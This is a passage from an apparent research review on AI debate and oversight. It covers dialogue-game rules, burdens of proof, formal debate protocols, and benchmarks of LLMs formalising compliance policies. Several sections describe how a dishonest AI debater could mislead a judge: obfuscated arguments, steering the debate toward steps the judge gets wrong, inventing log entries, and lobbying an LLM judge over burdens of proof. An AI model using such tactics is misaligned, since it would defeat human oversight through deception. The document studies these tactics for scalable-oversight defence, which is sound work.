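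## Burdens of proof, permitted moves and debate protocols

The requirement that two cases share a factor before a debater may cite one when arguing about the other is a rule about permitted moves. Researchers have designed systems of such rules, called dialogue games. Prakken's *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation* distinguishes argumentation-based inference, which concerns what follows from a given body of information, from argumentation-based dialogue, which concerns how parties argue to resolve a disagreement. In a debate, two sides that both want to win supply the information one statement at a time, so the rules have to cover what each side may say, when the debate ends and who loses an unsettled issue.

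### Moves and commitments

In 1995, Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe defined a persuasion dialogue as one that aims to resolve a conflict of opinion, with each participant trying to win the others over. Prakken's *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (2006) reviews formal versions of such dialogues and lists their most common moves.

| Move | What the speaker does | Effect on the speaker's commitments |
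|---|---|---|
| claim p | asserts p | adds p |
| why p | challenges p and asks for reasons | none |
| p since S | gives S as reasons for p | adds S and, in some systems, p |
| concede p | admits p | adds p |
| retract p | withdraws p | removes p |

A player's commitment store is the public list of statements that the player currently stands by. It need not match the player's beliefs. For example, an accused person can plead innocence while knowing they are guilty. This suits debates between AI systems, whose beliefs are hard to inspect. If a debater concedes that there was a fraud hold and denies it three turns later, a program can find the contradiction by comparing the denial with the store.

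A protocol specifies which moves are legal at each point, and the dialogue ends when no legal move remains. An outcome rule then determines the winner. The proponent of a claim can win only while still committed to it, and the opponent only while not committed to it. The players may also have to respect a fixed context that neither can dispute, such as the law in a legal case. In a compliance debate, the context would be the policy and its priorities.

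A program can enforce such rules. The argument-technology group arg.tech (2014) wrote one of Prakken's games in a machine-readable language. The game has alternating turns and public commitment stores, and its opening move must be a claim or an argument.

### An irrelevant reply

In *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, Prakken (2005) requires every move after the first to attack or surrender to an earlier move by the other player. Leaving surrenders aside, a move is "in" if all the attacks on it are "out", and "out" otherwise. The proponent is winning whenever the first move is in, so the debate always has a provisional winner. Under the strictest relevance rule, a player may attack only if the attack changes who is winning.

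Suppose P accuses the assistant in the fraud-hold case and O defends it.

| Move | Content | Replies to | Winning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | claim violation | – | P |
| O2 | why violation | P1 | O |
| P3 | violation since disclosed | O2 | P |
| O4 | no violation since verified | P3 | O |
| P5 | exception does not apply since hold | O4 | P |
| O6 | why hold | P5 | O |
| P7 | hold since the account record shows it | O6 | P |
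| O8 | hold does not count since approved | P5 | O |
| P9 | hold since the fraud team's e-mail confirms it | O6 | O (move rejected) |

The protocol rejects P's e-mail at move 9, even though it is genuine and on topic and might well impress a judge. P7 has already answered O6, so a second answer changes nothing while O8 stands. P must challenge the approval, argue against it, or retract the charge and lose. Similarly, O could not have answered P5 by describing the customer's distress, because no rule in the policy makes distress a reason against the hold.

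The relevance rule tests only whether a move would matter if it were true, so an invented log entry cancelling the approval would pass. O could ask "why" and force P to produce the entry, but this catches the invention only if O thinks to ask and somebody checks the log.

Move O8 is legal only because this protocol lets a player return to an earlier move and answer it again. Stricter protocols allow one reply to each move, much like the single line of argument in the 2018 debate proposal. Prakken thinks strict protocols may be best when time and resources are short, but they don't suit policies with several independent exceptions.

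Prakken's framework also requires a successful attack to remain successful after the players add reasons for the premises. Comparing arguments by their weakest link violates this requirement, because a new reason can be the weakest part of the argument it supports. A debater who answered the challenge "why hold" with a low-ranked rule could lose an attack that had worked until then.

Dialogue games are closely tied to the semantics of attack graphs. In the game for grounded semantics, as in Prakken and Sartor's proof dialogues, an argument is justified if its proponent has a winning strategy, meaning a way to answer anything the opponent could say. Fan and Toni, in *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, prove a formal connection between dialogues in assumption-based argumentation and three well-known semantics. But a debater may fail to find a winning strategy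 even when one exists. For example, P may never think to question the approval.

### Carneades and standards of proof

When the records of the supervisor's approval conflict, grounded semantics leaves the whole case undecided. Courts avoid this outcome by making one side responsible for each issue. Thomas Gordon, Henry Prakken and Douglas Walton built this practice into Carneades, a model they published in 2007. In Carneades, each issue has its own proof standard, and each argument for or against a statement has a weight between 0 and 1. An argument counts only if its premises hold. The standards, some of which Gordon and Walton added later, include these:

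| Standard | A statement meets it if |
|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | at least one argument supports it |
| Preponderance of the evidence | the strongest argument for it outweighs the strongest against it |
| Clear and convincing evidence | in addition, the strongest argument for it is above a threshold α, and its lead is above a threshold β |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | in addition, the strongest argument against it is below a threshold γ |

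These standards compare only the strongest argument on each side, so a debater gains nothing by phrasing the same argument three ways. But three independent pieces of weak evidence also count for no more than one.

Lawyers distinguish two burdens. A party with the burden of production must offer some evidence before an issue can be considered. A party with the burden of persuasion loses the issue if the evidence doesn't meet the standard of proof by the end. The two burdens can fall on different parties. In many legal systems, a defendant who pleads self-defence must produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

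Carneades represents this division by sorting an argument's premises into three types. The party making the argument must support its ordinary premises if they are disputed. Assumptions hold until somebody questions them, and an exception counts only once it has sufficient support. The accuser in the fraud-hold case therefore doesn't have to begin by proving that no supervisor approved the disclosure, because approval matters only if somebody produces a record of it.

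Suppose one record shows an approval and another shows a refusal, and nobody disputes the rest of the case. The table gives the verdict for three pairs of weights, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.3.

| Weight of approval record / refusal record | Defence must prove approval by preponderance | Defence must prove approval by clear and convincing evidence | Accuser must prove there was no approval by preponderance |
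|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.5 | compliant | violation | compliant |
| 0.6 / 0.6 | violation | violation | compliant |
| 0.5 / 0.7 | violation | violation | violation |

Raising the standard of proof in the first row reverses the verdict on identical evidence, as does moving the burden from the defence to the accuser in the second. As with base scores, someone has to choose the thresholds and weights, but a rule now settles ties predictably.

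### Who should carry the burden

If a safety policy does not assign the burden of proof, the judge has to, perhaps without saying so and perhaps differently from one run to the next. An edit can also shift the burden by accident. For example, a developer may rewrite "disclose only if a supervisor has approved" as "do not disclose if a supervisor has refused" without realizing that, when there is no record either way, the first version forbids disclosure and the second permits it.

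Who should carry the burden of proof depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Before an agent deletes a database, it makes sense to require clear evidence of permission, since wrongly blocking the command usually causes a delay of a few minutes and wrongly allowing it may be irreversible. The soft denials in Claude Code's classifier already work roughly like this. If a company suspends a customer's account after finding a violation, the accuser should carry the burden.

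A single policy can divide the burdens of proof by issue. In the fraud-hold case, it could require the accuser to prove the disclosure and the hold, and the defence to prove the identity check and the approval. Each side would then prove the facts that help it, and PROLEG separates general rules from exceptions in the same way. *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* (Prakken, 2008) adds a neutral adjudicator who can allocate burdens during the dialogue. This flexibility is useful in court, but debaters could try to persuade an LLM judge to allocate the burdens in their favour, so it seems safer to fix them in the policy.

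### When telling the truth wins

Research on AI debate has mostly developed separately from dialogue games. Its main theoretical question is whether the rules make honesty the best strategy. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simple model called feature debate, in which the world is a list of facts and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Each debater reveals one true fact per turn, for N turns. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly, except that it ignores that the debaters chose which facts to reveal.

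If the answer depends on at most N facts, the debate favours the truth, because either debater can reveal them all. With N + 1 relevant facts, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three ways for this to happen, all of which could occur in compliance debates:

- Proving one side takes more turns than proving the other. To show that an assistant followed all forty clauses of a policy, an honest defender has to go through forty clauses, while a dishonest accuser can avoid mentioning them.
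- Each new fact reverses the answer, so the result depends on where the debate stops. The four arguments in the fraud-hold case behave in this way.
- A debater raises an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, and the opponent spends a turn explaining it away. Enough of these problems exhaust the judge's patience.

Dialogue rules help with some of this. Requiring the accuser to name the clause the assistant allegedly broke reduces forty questions to one. Letting the debate continue until the losing side has no relevant move prevents it from stopping after the fraud hold. But the relevance rule doesn't prevent stalling, because raising an unlikely problem changes who is winning until somebody answers it.

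Kovařík and Carey also suggest reversing the order in which the debaters speak, a test that can be run without knowing the correct answer. If this changes their scores a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

Some researchers thought Prakken's work on dialogue was particularly suitable for AI debate but found Dung's frameworks less relevant, partly because Dung takes the arguments and their structure as given, while they wanted to know how arguments relate to the facts. This is a good objection for open questions, such as where to go on holiday, but a written policy supplies much of the structure in advance, though not the facts.

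### Debate with limited computing power

The original theory of debate assumed that the honest debater had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption for problems whose solutions a person could check by reading a long but complete argument. If checking takes T steps, the honest debater needs only about T log T steps, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The human judge answers the same number of questions however long the argument is.

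In the simplest version, debater A writes out every step, debater B names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol also uses cross-examination, the questioning of separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate. In a compliance debate, A could apply the policy to the log line by line, and B could object that line 212 treats a refused approval as granted.

People don't always agree about a single step, so a second version treats each human judgement as random. A states the probability that a person would accept the step, and if B objects, the judge samples human answers to see whether A's figure is close enough. The honest side then wins at least three times in five, and repetition raises this rate. K measures how strongly a small shift in individual judgements can affect the final answer. The number of questions grows with K², so the protocol saves few questions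 when K is large.

Both versions assume that the judge's answers to these small questions define what is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is wrong about some subset of questions. LLM judges probably make such errors, since Alloula and colleagues found that these judges hold on to their own sense of what is unsafe when the policy differs. A dishonest debater could steer the dispute towards a step that the judge reliably gets wrong.

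### Flaws that neither debater can find

Writing out every step is impractical for very large tasks, so other protocols let the debaters break a claim into parts and examine only some of them. This allows obfuscated arguments, a problem Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater divides a false claim into many smaller claims, at least one of which is false, but neither debater can feasibly find the false one.

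*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses prime numbers to show how a debater can win with a false argument when the opponent can't locate the error. Let x be the product of two very large primes, and suppose debater A says that x is prime. A splits the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. A fast test tells both debaters that x isn't prime, so both know that at least one of A's claims about the intervals is false. But to find an interval that contains a factor, debater B would have to factor x, and no known method can do this in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. B therefore probably picks an interval with no factor in it and loses.

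This trick requires a larger debate than the fraud-hold case, such as one about whether an agent's million lines of code could ever leak customer data.

Prover-estimator debate removes the need for the opponent to find the flaw in an argument. The prover, Alice, divides the claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and may argue that Bob's probability is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until it reaches a question that a person can answer. Alice is rewarded for Bob's errors only if she correctly identifies whether his probabilities are too high or too low, so she gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither of them can locate.

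The guarantee for an honest Alice depends on stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose a claim is true if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies (a sixth of all the studies) would have to be wrong to reverse the result, so ρ is 4. If the claim needs all of 100 studies to be right, ρ is 100.

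Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover is guaranteed a positive average reward if she has a stable argument and can answer its parts. They also prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power can keep a dishonest prover's reward low on average over questions. The extra computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step. An honest prover loses if all her arguments are unstable, which is safe but means the protocol may reject true claims. The theorem in the first preprint, from 2025, had an error in its definition of stability, which the 2026 version corrects.

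### The protocol of October 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and answers each one, and a rule the debaters agreed on beforehand combines the answers. Bob then calculates how sensitive the result is to errors, using a measure called fractional block sensitivity. If the sensitivity exceeds the limit ρ, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from this calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. After d rounds, a person answers the remaining question.

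If Alice's original answer is false, each run exposes her with a probability of at least

1 / ρᵈ

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a single run has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a liar, so 191 runs catch one at least 95% of the time. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking them all would take 970,299 questions. Bob needs to know how the answers combine, but he doesn't need to know which subclaim is false.

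The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. They call this "instance-optimal" because the limit applies to each problem separately.

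| Protocol | What its designers prove | Assumption about the judge | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient | An honest debater with limited computing power wins against an unlimited liar | Right about any single step, or gives answers with a fixed probability | A complete argument that people could check |
| Prover-estimator | An honest prover profits, and a dishonest one gains little on average | Right about the final small question | A stable argument with few subclaims per step |
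| Instance-optimal | Honesty is the best strategy on every question, with enough runs | Right about the final small question | An argument with low sensitivity |

### What an argument graph would add

The protocol of Li and colleagues needs an agreed rule for combining answers, and an argument graph with a fixed semantics provides such a rule. In the fraud-hold case, suppose Alice says that the assistant complied because the four facts (disclosure, identity check, hold and approval) are all true. Only an error about the identity check or the approval could change the verdict to a violation. The sensitivity is therefore 2, and Bob should check each of those two facts half the time. A program could calculate the sensitivity and the checking rates from the graph.

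The claim that an assistant followed all forty clauses of a policy has a sensitivity of 40, because a breach of any one clause would make it false, whereas the claim that it broke one particular clause has a sensitivity of 1. Accusations therefore take much less work to check than general assurances of compliance, which is another reason to make the accuser name a clause.

A graph wouldn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. It would let B rebut the conclusion directly if B had separate evidence, such as the fast test for primes. But if B suspects a flaw and can't say where it is, B may have no attack to enter, and grounded semantics accepts an argument that nobody attacks. The policy could put the burden on whoever relies on a long argument to show that it is stable. A graph also can't make the judge's answers about individual facts correct, and all three guarantees depend on those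 answers.

### Experiments with ordinary debate

Two studies from 2026 tested debates without argument graphs or formal move rules. In one, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known answers. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

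They also reviewed a selection of transcripts in which the judge was right and recorded how often it worked through the problem itself rather than summarising what the debaters wrote.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
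| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. The experiment used only five pairs of models, and neither condition held in the last two, so it can't separate the effects of the two conditions from each other or from general ability. The size of the gain also depended on the prompt, and a simpler prompt reduced it to 7.3 points for the larger Qwen pair.

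Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems when it saw only the opening statements. This seems to count against elaborate dialogue rules where one good objection is enough, as when a single counterexample refutes a program. Debates about policy can need further replies because a policy can have an exception to an exception. If a critic raised the fraud hold and the debate stopped there, the judge would reach the wrong verdict.

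*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. The experiments covered consultancy, debate, debate followed by a question on a related subtopic, group discussion, and discussion with two language models.

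| Format for human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate on the same question and from weighted voting were statistically significant, while the other two changes were not. Part of the difference between debate and consultancy may come from the debate group's low starting point, since its members did worse than chance before reading anything. Even after the debate, people chose the wrong one of two statements more than 40% of the time. The improvement may be useful on an unfamiliar subject, but judgments with that error rate are far too unreliable for deciding compliance.

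The results for LLM judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Without an induced belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that narrowly missed significance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues instructed judges to start from a false belief, debate corrected some of them, particularly Gemini 2.5 Pro, but made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse. These judges may have been following their prompt rather than holding the belief as a person would.

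Discussion among judges did little to improve accuracy. Human accuracy stayed at about 62% after group discussion. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were 49.0% accurate when they voted independently and 44.0% accurate when they had to reach a consensus.

With an argument graph, an organisation would also have to choose whether its judges vote on the verdict or on the facts. Suppose one judge finds that the fraud-hold caller was verified and the disclosure approved, a second accepts only the identity check, and a third accepts only the approval. The disclosure required both, so two of the three judges find a violation, and a vote on the verdict goes against the assistant. But two of the three also accept each fact, so a solver that computes the verdict from a vote on the facts would find no violation. Voting on the facts gives the verdict a single set of reasons that someone can challenge, even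 though most of the judges disagree with the result.

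## Turning policies and debates into formal arguments

A solver can compute a verdict from judges' votes on the facts only after somebody has written the policy as rules and recorded which arguments attack which. The first premise in the case for formal structure was that a system can do this faithfully. Three jobs are involved:

- writing the policy as rules, once for each version of the policy
- extracting the facts, arguments and attacks from each debate
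- computing which arguments stand

A hybrid system usually leaves only the last job to a program, while an LLM judge working alone does all three in one pass.

### How one mistake reverses a verdict

In the fraud-hold case, the customer was verified (B), the account had a hold (C) and a supervisor had approved lifting it (D), so the charge of a violation (A) fails. The table shows what a solver accepts under grounded semantics if its input contains a single mistake.

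| Mistake in the input | Job | Accepted arguments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | B, D | compliant |
| The rules omit that an approval lifts a hold | writing | A, C | violation |
| The approval attacks the identity check instead of the hold | extracting | A, C, D | violation |
| The rules omit fraud holds altogether | writing | B | compliant |

The solver makes no error in any row. The verdict in the last row happens to be right, but the same rules would clear an assistant that disclosed data from a held account without approval.

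Reviewers' time is better spent checking rules than checking attacks between arguments, because a missing rule affects every case it should govern, while a misplaced attack affects only one. Arguments and attacks must be extracted correctly in every new debate.

### Writing a policy as rules

Horner and colleagues compared rules written by language models with 52 rules that experts had written for the complaints section of the Australian telecommunications code. GPT-4o, fine-tuned on other parts of the code, wrote 45 rules. Of these, 36 (80%) matched an expert rule in both conditions and conclusion, so the model recovered 69% of the expert rules. In the final experiments, the models never confused obligations, permissions and prohibitions.

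The models' errors were mostly in the conditions, which were often too many, too few or wrong. One output contained four rules about when a supplier may close a complaint but omitted the general rule that it must not close one. Without that rule, the permissions have nothing to override, and a supplier could close complaints at will without breaking any rule. The models also mishandled cross-references. The code allows a supplier to close a complaint after complying with certain other clauses. The models created conditions for this compliance but did not reuse them when formalising those clauses, so a solver could never establish that the supplier had complied.

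Some of the unmatched rules may have been correct, because the scoring penalised valid rules that the experts had left out. Experts also disagree. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders formalised the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. When they worked independently, only about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. After they settled on a common vocabulary, between 26% and 53% did. A company can at least ask whoever wrote its policy which reading is right, but only if someone notices that the policy can be read in more than one way.

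Exceptions are the hardest part of a policy to formalize. *From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) uses the term "silent scope omission" for when a model applies a general rule but drops an exception nested inside it. Its benchmark, NormBench, has 2,290 items from Chinese law, American tax law, the EU's data protection regulation and corporate policies. For each item, a model has to build a tree that shows which clause overrides which and links every part to its source text.

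Three leading models from late 2025 were fairly good at quoting, and the text supported 71% to 79% of the passages they pointed to. They were poor at connecting the passages, with F1 scores between 0.21 and 0.25. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. GPT-5.2 scored 0.22 on clauses without exceptions, 0.18 on clauses with one, and 0.07 when an exception had its own exception. The fraud-hold policy nests exceptions one level deeper than that.

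The measure is strict, since a passage that starts a few words too early can count as a miss. A more forgiving comparison of the trees gave these models about 0.6. The task is also hard for people, and on complex clauses, legally trained annotators initially agreed only 66% of the time on how all the exceptions attached. But the models also made structural errors as well as boundary errors. In a sample of 200 drafts by a strong model, annotators found only 40% structurally correct as written.

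Correcting such drafts is much quicker than writing rules from scratch. The whole benchmark took about 232 hours of expert work, or around six minutes per item. The format also helps, because every exception must appear twice, as a condition of its own branch and as an exclusion in the general rule, and a program can reject a tree that is missing either one. If the model left an exception out of both places, the program can at best search the policy for words such as "unless" and "except".

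### Amazon's verifier

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a system Amazon Web Services sells for checking a chatbot's answers against a policy. A language model first translates the policy document into logical rules, which people can inspect and correct. Three language models then separately translate each chatbot answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver compares the translations and tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the policy. By default, ARc approves an answer only if all three translations agree in meaning.

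An and colleagues measure success mainly by soundness, which they define as

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all answers checked)

They aim for at least 99%. They also report recall, the share of correct answers that the system approves. Their main test had 563 questions and answers about 59 documents, run three times each, with rules that nobody had corrected by hand.

| Method | Soundness | Recall | Wrong approvals among all approvals |
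|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 10 of 179 |
| ARc, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 27 of 344 |
| Three LLM judgments must agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 30 of 396 |
| One LLM judge with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 55.0% | 49 of 671 |

ARc met the target, but a system can score well on this definition of soundness by approving very little. One that approved nothing would score 100%, so An and colleagues also report recall. Most of ARc's lead comes from approving fewer answers. Of the answers it approved, 5.6% were wrong, compared with 7.6% for the three LLM judgments. With a single translation, ARc was no better than the LLM judges on this measure, so the improvement came from comparing several translations and discarding those that disagreed, not from adding a solver alone.

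An and colleagues defend the low recall by arguing that a wrong approval does more harm than a delay, and that a chatbot can revise an answer ARc has not approved. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, although both figures are based on ARc's own verdicts. The defence is good for a customer-service chatbot but weaker for adjudication, where somebody has to decide the case. There, a system that approves fewer than one in six correct answers would leave most of the work to people.

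Human correction of the rules improved both measures. An and colleagues tested this on Ryanair's refund policy, which states early on that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and later lists special circumstances in which they do. The automatic translation included the general rule and a rule that passengers who were denied boarding get a refund, but did not mark the second as an exception to the first. As a result, when a passenger who had been denied boarding asked about a refund, ARc classified the correct answer as impossible.

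After several hours of corrections, recall rose from 25% to 45.5% and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The test had only 62 items, and the reviewers had used some of them while making the corrections. The denied-boarding error was also relatively easy to find, because the two rules contradicted each other and ARc identified them. If the translation had missed the later section entirely, ARc would have found no contradiction and confidently rejected the passenger's claim.

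### Compiling a policy into a program

A model can help find exceptions that a translation has missed by searching for cases where the rules and the policy conflict. Mazza and Levi (2026) do this in *SCOPE* with a system that compiles a policy into a Python program. The program sends narrow questions to a small language model, uses ordinary code to extract details such as counts and passages of text, and combines the results into a verdict. For the fraud-hold policy, it might use the model to check whether the assistant disclosed account data, then look up the hold and the approval in the log.

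Claude Opus 4.8 writes the program, starting with the policy itself as a single question. It runs the program on human-labelled examples, traces each wrong verdict to a badly worded question or to the code that combines the answers, and revises the program. Other instances of the model then invent cases on which the program and the policy seem likely to differ, such as a held account with a supervisor's approval. A "teacher" model reads the full policy and labels each invented case without seeing the intended label, and the case is kept only if the two labels match. The cycle repeats up to eight times.

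Mazza and Levi tested SCOPE on four tasks, including deciding whether a support agent escalated a complaint at the right time and checking a plan contained in a long log. With GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, accuracy ranged from 0.38 to 0.60 when the model received the policy directly and from 0.78 to 0.87 when it ran SCOPE's program. Without the invented cases, accuracy fell by four to six points on three of the tasks and did not change on the fourth.

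SCOPE helped stronger models less. The strongest of three models beat the weakest by 0.26 in average accuracy when Mazza and Levi only optimised the prompt, but by 0.09 when they used SCOPE. On one task, the search with Gemini 3.5 Flash ended with a single question and no decomposition. GPT-5.5, given the whole policy and plenty of time to reason, scored between 0.82 and 0.94 without a program. But it was less stable, changing its answer on 37% of the items in five runs of one task, compared with 5% to 7% for two open models running SCOPE's program.

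SCOPE's programs can only be as faithful to the policy as the teacher's interpretation of it. Requiring two labels to match removes some mistakes, but if the teacher and the inventor misread an exception in the same way, the program will reproduce the error. The people who label the initial examples are the only independent check, and they may not have included a case where the exception matters.

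### Extracting arguments from a debate

Even a perfect set of rules is of little use if the system misunderstands what the debaters said. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 46 tasks from 33 existing argumentation datasets. The best model, GPT-4.1, averaged about 0.60 on the extraction tasks, which include deciding whether one passage attacks or supports another. No model scored above 0.27 on a task that required exact boundaries between argumentative and other text, even after training on that task. The errors about attack and support matter more, because a verdict seldom depends on exactly where an argument begins.

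A further difficulty with legal arguments is recognising what kind of argument a passage makes. Held and Habernal (2025), in *Contemporary LLMs struggle with extracting formal legal arguments*, used judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which experts had marked fifteen types of argument, such as distinguishing a precedent. After training on this data, Llama 3.3 70B found the argumentative passages with F1 scores of 0.95 to 0.97 in most set-ups, but scored only 0.30 when it also had to name the type of argument. A much smaller, older model pretrained on legal text scored 0.41.

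These averages give every type equal weight, though four of the fifteen types each appear only once in the test set. When Held and Habernal weighted the types by frequency, the best Llama set-up matched the older model at 0.73. Llama was therefore worse mainly at rare types of argument. This is a concern for policy debates, where an exception that rarely applies can decide the case.

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to reconstructing an attack graph. Four models received the text of each debate and had to identify which arguments attacked or supported which. An answer counted only if both the pair of arguments and the relation were right. With worked examples in the prompt, the average F1 was 0.71 on short DebatePedia debates of about 13 arguments each. On the play *Twelve Angry Men*, it was 0.59 at best, and the models did better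 on the act with 11 arguments than on those with 33 and 39.

Sanayei and colleagues also asked the models to rank the arguments by strength and compared the rankings with those of QuAD, a gradual semantics closely related to DF-QuAD. The best average correlation was 0.46 on DebatePedia and 0.35 on the play, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they shuffled the arguments given to Llama 3 70B without changing any attack or support, its correlation with worked examples fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. Shuffling would not change QuAD's result. The study used older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Command R+), and current ones would probably score higher.

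How accurate would extraction have to be? Suppose a model finds each of the three attacks in the fraud-hold case with probability p, independently of the others, and never invents an attack. The verdict is right if the model finds B's attack on A, unless it also finds C's attack on B but misses D's attack on C. The probability of a correct verdict is therefore

p × (1 − p × (1 − p))

The verdict is correct 55% of the time at p = 0.7, 82% at p = 0.9, and 98% at p = 0.99. The first figure is hardly better than a coin toss. At p = 0.9, a model finds 90% of attacks, which would look impressive on a benchmark, but it still gets 18% of verdicts wrong.

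Compliance debates can avoid much of this difficulty. If debaters must name the move they are answering, as in Prakken's dialogue games, nobody needs to infer the links from free text, although a debater could still declare a false one. If the policy already exists as ASPIC+ rules, the model only has to establish whether there was a disclosure, an identity check, a hold and an approval. The harder extraction is then needed only for arguments about evidence and open-textured words such as "emergency".

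### Computing which arguments stand

Once the rules and facts are explicit, a program can compute the outcome exactly. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do the same, using 1,440 problems in ASPIC+, the framework of rules, exceptions and priorities used above for the fraud hold. The problems cover twelve tasks, from working out which claims stand to adding an argument that overturns one. A symbolic engine checks the answers. When Deveci and colleagues rescored the models with an independently written engine, no overall result changed by more than 0.1 percentage points.

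Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of the 18 models, solving 82.4% of the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 62.9%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 45.0%. The test included no Claude models and none of OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, so it does not show what the strongest current models can do.

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the most trouble with diagnosing defeats, which requires identifying where the support for a rejected claim fails and which arguments are responsible. It answered 57.5% of these problems completely correctly, although its average score with partial credit was 93.6 out of 100. But someone appealing a verdict needs to know exactly which argument defeated theirs, and an answer that names one wrong argument could lead them to contest the wrong thing.

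The principle used to compare arguments also seemed to matter. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9% of the problems that used the last-link principle and 71.8% of those that used weakest link. These were different problems, so the gap may not come from the principle alone. Deveci and colleagues checked this on one task with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. When they changed 60 weakest-link problems to last link, the model's success rate rose from 16.7% to 26.7%. Changing last-link problems to weakest link lowered its success rate only slightly, and that difference could be due to chance.

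Training helped Qwen3.5-4B a great deal. With the engine's checks as the reward, its success rate on new problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. The improvement was very uneven:

| Type of task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a set of rules or premises to get a required result | 24.4% | 80.0% |
| Analysing or formalising a given dispute | 16.4% | 26.6% |

A debater mostly needs the skill in the first row and a judge needs the skill in the second, so this kind of training could produce much better debaters without producing much better judges. The result comes from a single training run, and the two kinds of task differ in difficulty. Any change that works counts as a solution, while an analysis has to be right in every detail. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model good at finding winning arguments can also tell which side has won.

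Nearly all the problems in ArgGYM are written in symbols, so they test computation but not the ability to read a policy. A program can do that computation without error, so even a model that scored 82% would be a poor substitute for the engine used to mark its answers.

### Failures that disappear

Simple chains of exceptions in ordinary language are a better test of what a strong LLM judge can do without a solver. For *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) wrote 225 scenarios for rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". Their company, Aethis, makes a rule engine for such decisions, so it has an interest in the result.

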